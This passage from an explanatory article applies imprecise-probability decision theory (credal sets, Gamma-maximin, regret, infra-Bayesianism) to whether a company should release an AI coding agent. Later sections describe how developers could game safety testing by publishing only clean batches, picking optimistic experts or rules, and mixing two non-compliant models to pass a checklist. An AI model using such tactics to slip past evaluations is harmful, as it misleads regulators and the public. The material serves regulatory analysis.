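High stakes also make averages less informative. At a failure rate of 0.1%, full release earns 90 units on an average batch of 100 tasks but loses an average of about 10 in the worst 5% of batches. At 3.3%, the average loss in the worst 5% is about 650 units. Financial analysts call this average the conditional value at risk. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combines it with credal sets. The method makes the set wider when a new case resembles fewer of the training examples, then applies Gamma-maximin to the large losses. In experiments that included cases unlike the training data, it avoided catastrophic decisions and gave up little average performance. The coding agent's test data contain no failures, so a similar calculation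 would still depend heavily on the experts.

### Could more tests change the decision?

Further tests are useful only if some possible result would change the decision. The table shows how many more clean tasks the company would need under the experts' original set of priors.

| Rule | Change | Further clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | From holding back to restricted release | 584 |
| Gamma-maximin | To full release | About 7,900 |
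| Minimax regret or midpoint | From restricted to full release | About 3,300 |

The chance of completing 584 tasks without a failure is about 56% if the true failure rate is 0.1%, and less than one in 100 million if it is 3.3%. Failures can settle some questions faster. Eight failures in the next 500 tasks would raise the lower end of the range to 0.58%, and full release would no longer be the best option under any of the priors.

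The company can also calculate the most it should pay for tests. Suppose it gives an 80% probability to a failure rate of 0.1% and 20% to 3.3%. Without more information, its best choice is restricted release, which earns an average of 0.415 units per task. If it could learn the true rate first, it would release fully at 0.1% and not at all at 3.3%, for an average of 0.72 units. The information is therefore worth about 0.3 units per future task, and no other probability within the experts' range raises this above about 0.31. Tests could be worth up to 31,000 units, or the cost of 310 serious failures, for an agent that will do 100,000 tasks, but at most 310 units for one that will do 1,000.

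Gamma-maximin gives strange advice about whether to test an agent. A company using the rule judges testing by the worst case, in which the agent is bad, the tests confirm this, and the company does what it would have done without them. It would therefore refuse to pay anything for testing, even though 584 clean tasks could change its decision about release.

More tests of the same kind may also not be enough to settle the decision. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample gets and require better data. Uncertainty about λ, the share of real tasks unlike the tests, is an identification problem. If λ could be 1% and the failure rate on those tasks could be as high as 100%, restricted release under Gamma-maximin requires about 2,040 further clean tasks instead of 584. If λ could be 2.5%,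 which is above the 2.4% at which restricted release stops being worthwhile, no number of clean tasks is enough.

### Deciding before the results arrive

A Bayesian with one prior can wait for the data, update, and choose the option that then looks best, and this always does as well as the best plan made in advance. Augustin (2003), in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures*, warns that someone who updates a set of priors and then applies a worst-case rule can do worse than the best advance plan.

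In the simplest case, the company knows that the agent's failure rate is either 0.1% (good) or 3.3% (bad), but has no idea how probable each is. It will run 100 test tasks and wants to minimise its greatest regret. The chance of seeing no failures is about 90% with the good agent and 3.5% with the bad one. If the company updates on the results before choosing, the probability that the agent is bad can still be anywhere from 0 to 100%, whether or not any task fails. The company therefore picks restricted release in both cases and makes no use of the tests. It could instead have planned to release fully after no failures and to hold back after any failure.

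| Plan | Expected regret if p is 0.1% | Expected regret if p is 3.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release after any result | 0.325 | 0.225 |
| Full release if clean, otherwise hold back | 0.086 | 0.080 |

The advance plan cuts the greatest expected regret by almost three quarters. But the company may not want to follow it after a clean batch. The greatest regret of full release then looks like 2.3 again, because the bad agent is still possible. The plan was good because a bad agent would rarely have produced a clean batch, but the later calculation leaves this out.

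Augustin does not say which calculation should take precedence. Judging the whole plan requires considering results that never occurred, but many Bayesians think only the actual data should affect a decision. Judging the whole plan does have a practical advantage for safety decisions. If a company announces before testing which results will lead to release, restriction or withdrawal, it cannot reinterpret an awkward result afterwards.

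Another solution is to change how the set updates. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI safety research, also judges choices by their worst case, but its update rule keeps a record of how the plan would have done if the data had been different. In the example, a bad agent produces a clean batch only 3.5% of the time, so after a clean batch the rule multiplies the regret of full release, 2.3, by 3.5% to get 0.08. It then recommends following the plan. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agents of this kind, built for simple repeated choices. Their agent had a lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents when it faced uncertainty it could not assign probabilities to. The problems were tiny compared with deciding whether to release an AI model.

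### What developers gain from vagueness and selective tests

A developer may prefer a wide range when the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous. It can keep the lower end below the limit by running few tests or adding an optimistic expert to its panel. When the developer has to prove that the model is safe, it has an incentive to leave out pessimistic experts and claim more precision than the evidence allows. A developer that sees the range before choosing a decision rule can also pick one that permits release, such as the Hurwicz rule with an α of 0.1.

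Selective testing is harder to notice. An agent with a failure rate of 3.3% has only a 3.5% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. But if the developer runs 20 such batches, there is about a 51% chance that at least one has no failures, and publishing only that batch would make a bad agent look good. Using a set of priors does not prevent this. Regulators can reduce the problem by requiring developers to register tests in advance and report all of them, or by choosing the tasks themselves.

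Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, look for rules that lead developers of unsafe models to stay out of the market by choice. In their scheme, a developer pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value depends on test results. Suppose the fee is £99 and the licence pays £100 if a randomly chosen task ends without a failure. If the failure rate is p, the expected profit in pounds is 1 − 100p, which happens to match the value of full release in the example. The regulator does not need to know the failure rate, because a developer that knows its rate is 3.3% expects to lose £2.30 and stays out, while one with a rate of 0.1% expects to gain 90p.

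Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme of this sort can separate all compliant developers from all others only if the forbidden patterns of test results form a credal set. In particular, any random mixture of two forbidden patterns must also be forbidden. A single limit on the failure rate meets this condition, but a checklist often does not. Suppose a checklist requires an agent's failure rate to be below 1% on database tasks and below 1% on other tasks. One model fails on 0.2% of database tasks and 1.5% of the rest, and another fails on 1.5% of database tasks and 0.2% of the rest. Both models break the rules, but a developer that picks one of them at random for each task fails on 0.85% of each kind and passes.

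The regulator could close this loophole by forbidding every such mixture, but it would then also reject a single model that fails on 0.85% of each kind of task, since the results look the same. It could instead accept the mixture, because customers face a failure rate below 1% on both kinds of task. That is reasonable if the limits exist to control average harm, but less so if each model's weakness is predictable enough for an attacker to exploit.

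The main version of the scheme assumes that developers know how their models will perform. A developer with a range of 0.1% to 3.3% knows only that its expected profit lies between a loss of £2.30 and a gain of 90p. A cautious developer would stay out even if its agent were good, and an optimistic one might enter with a bad agent.
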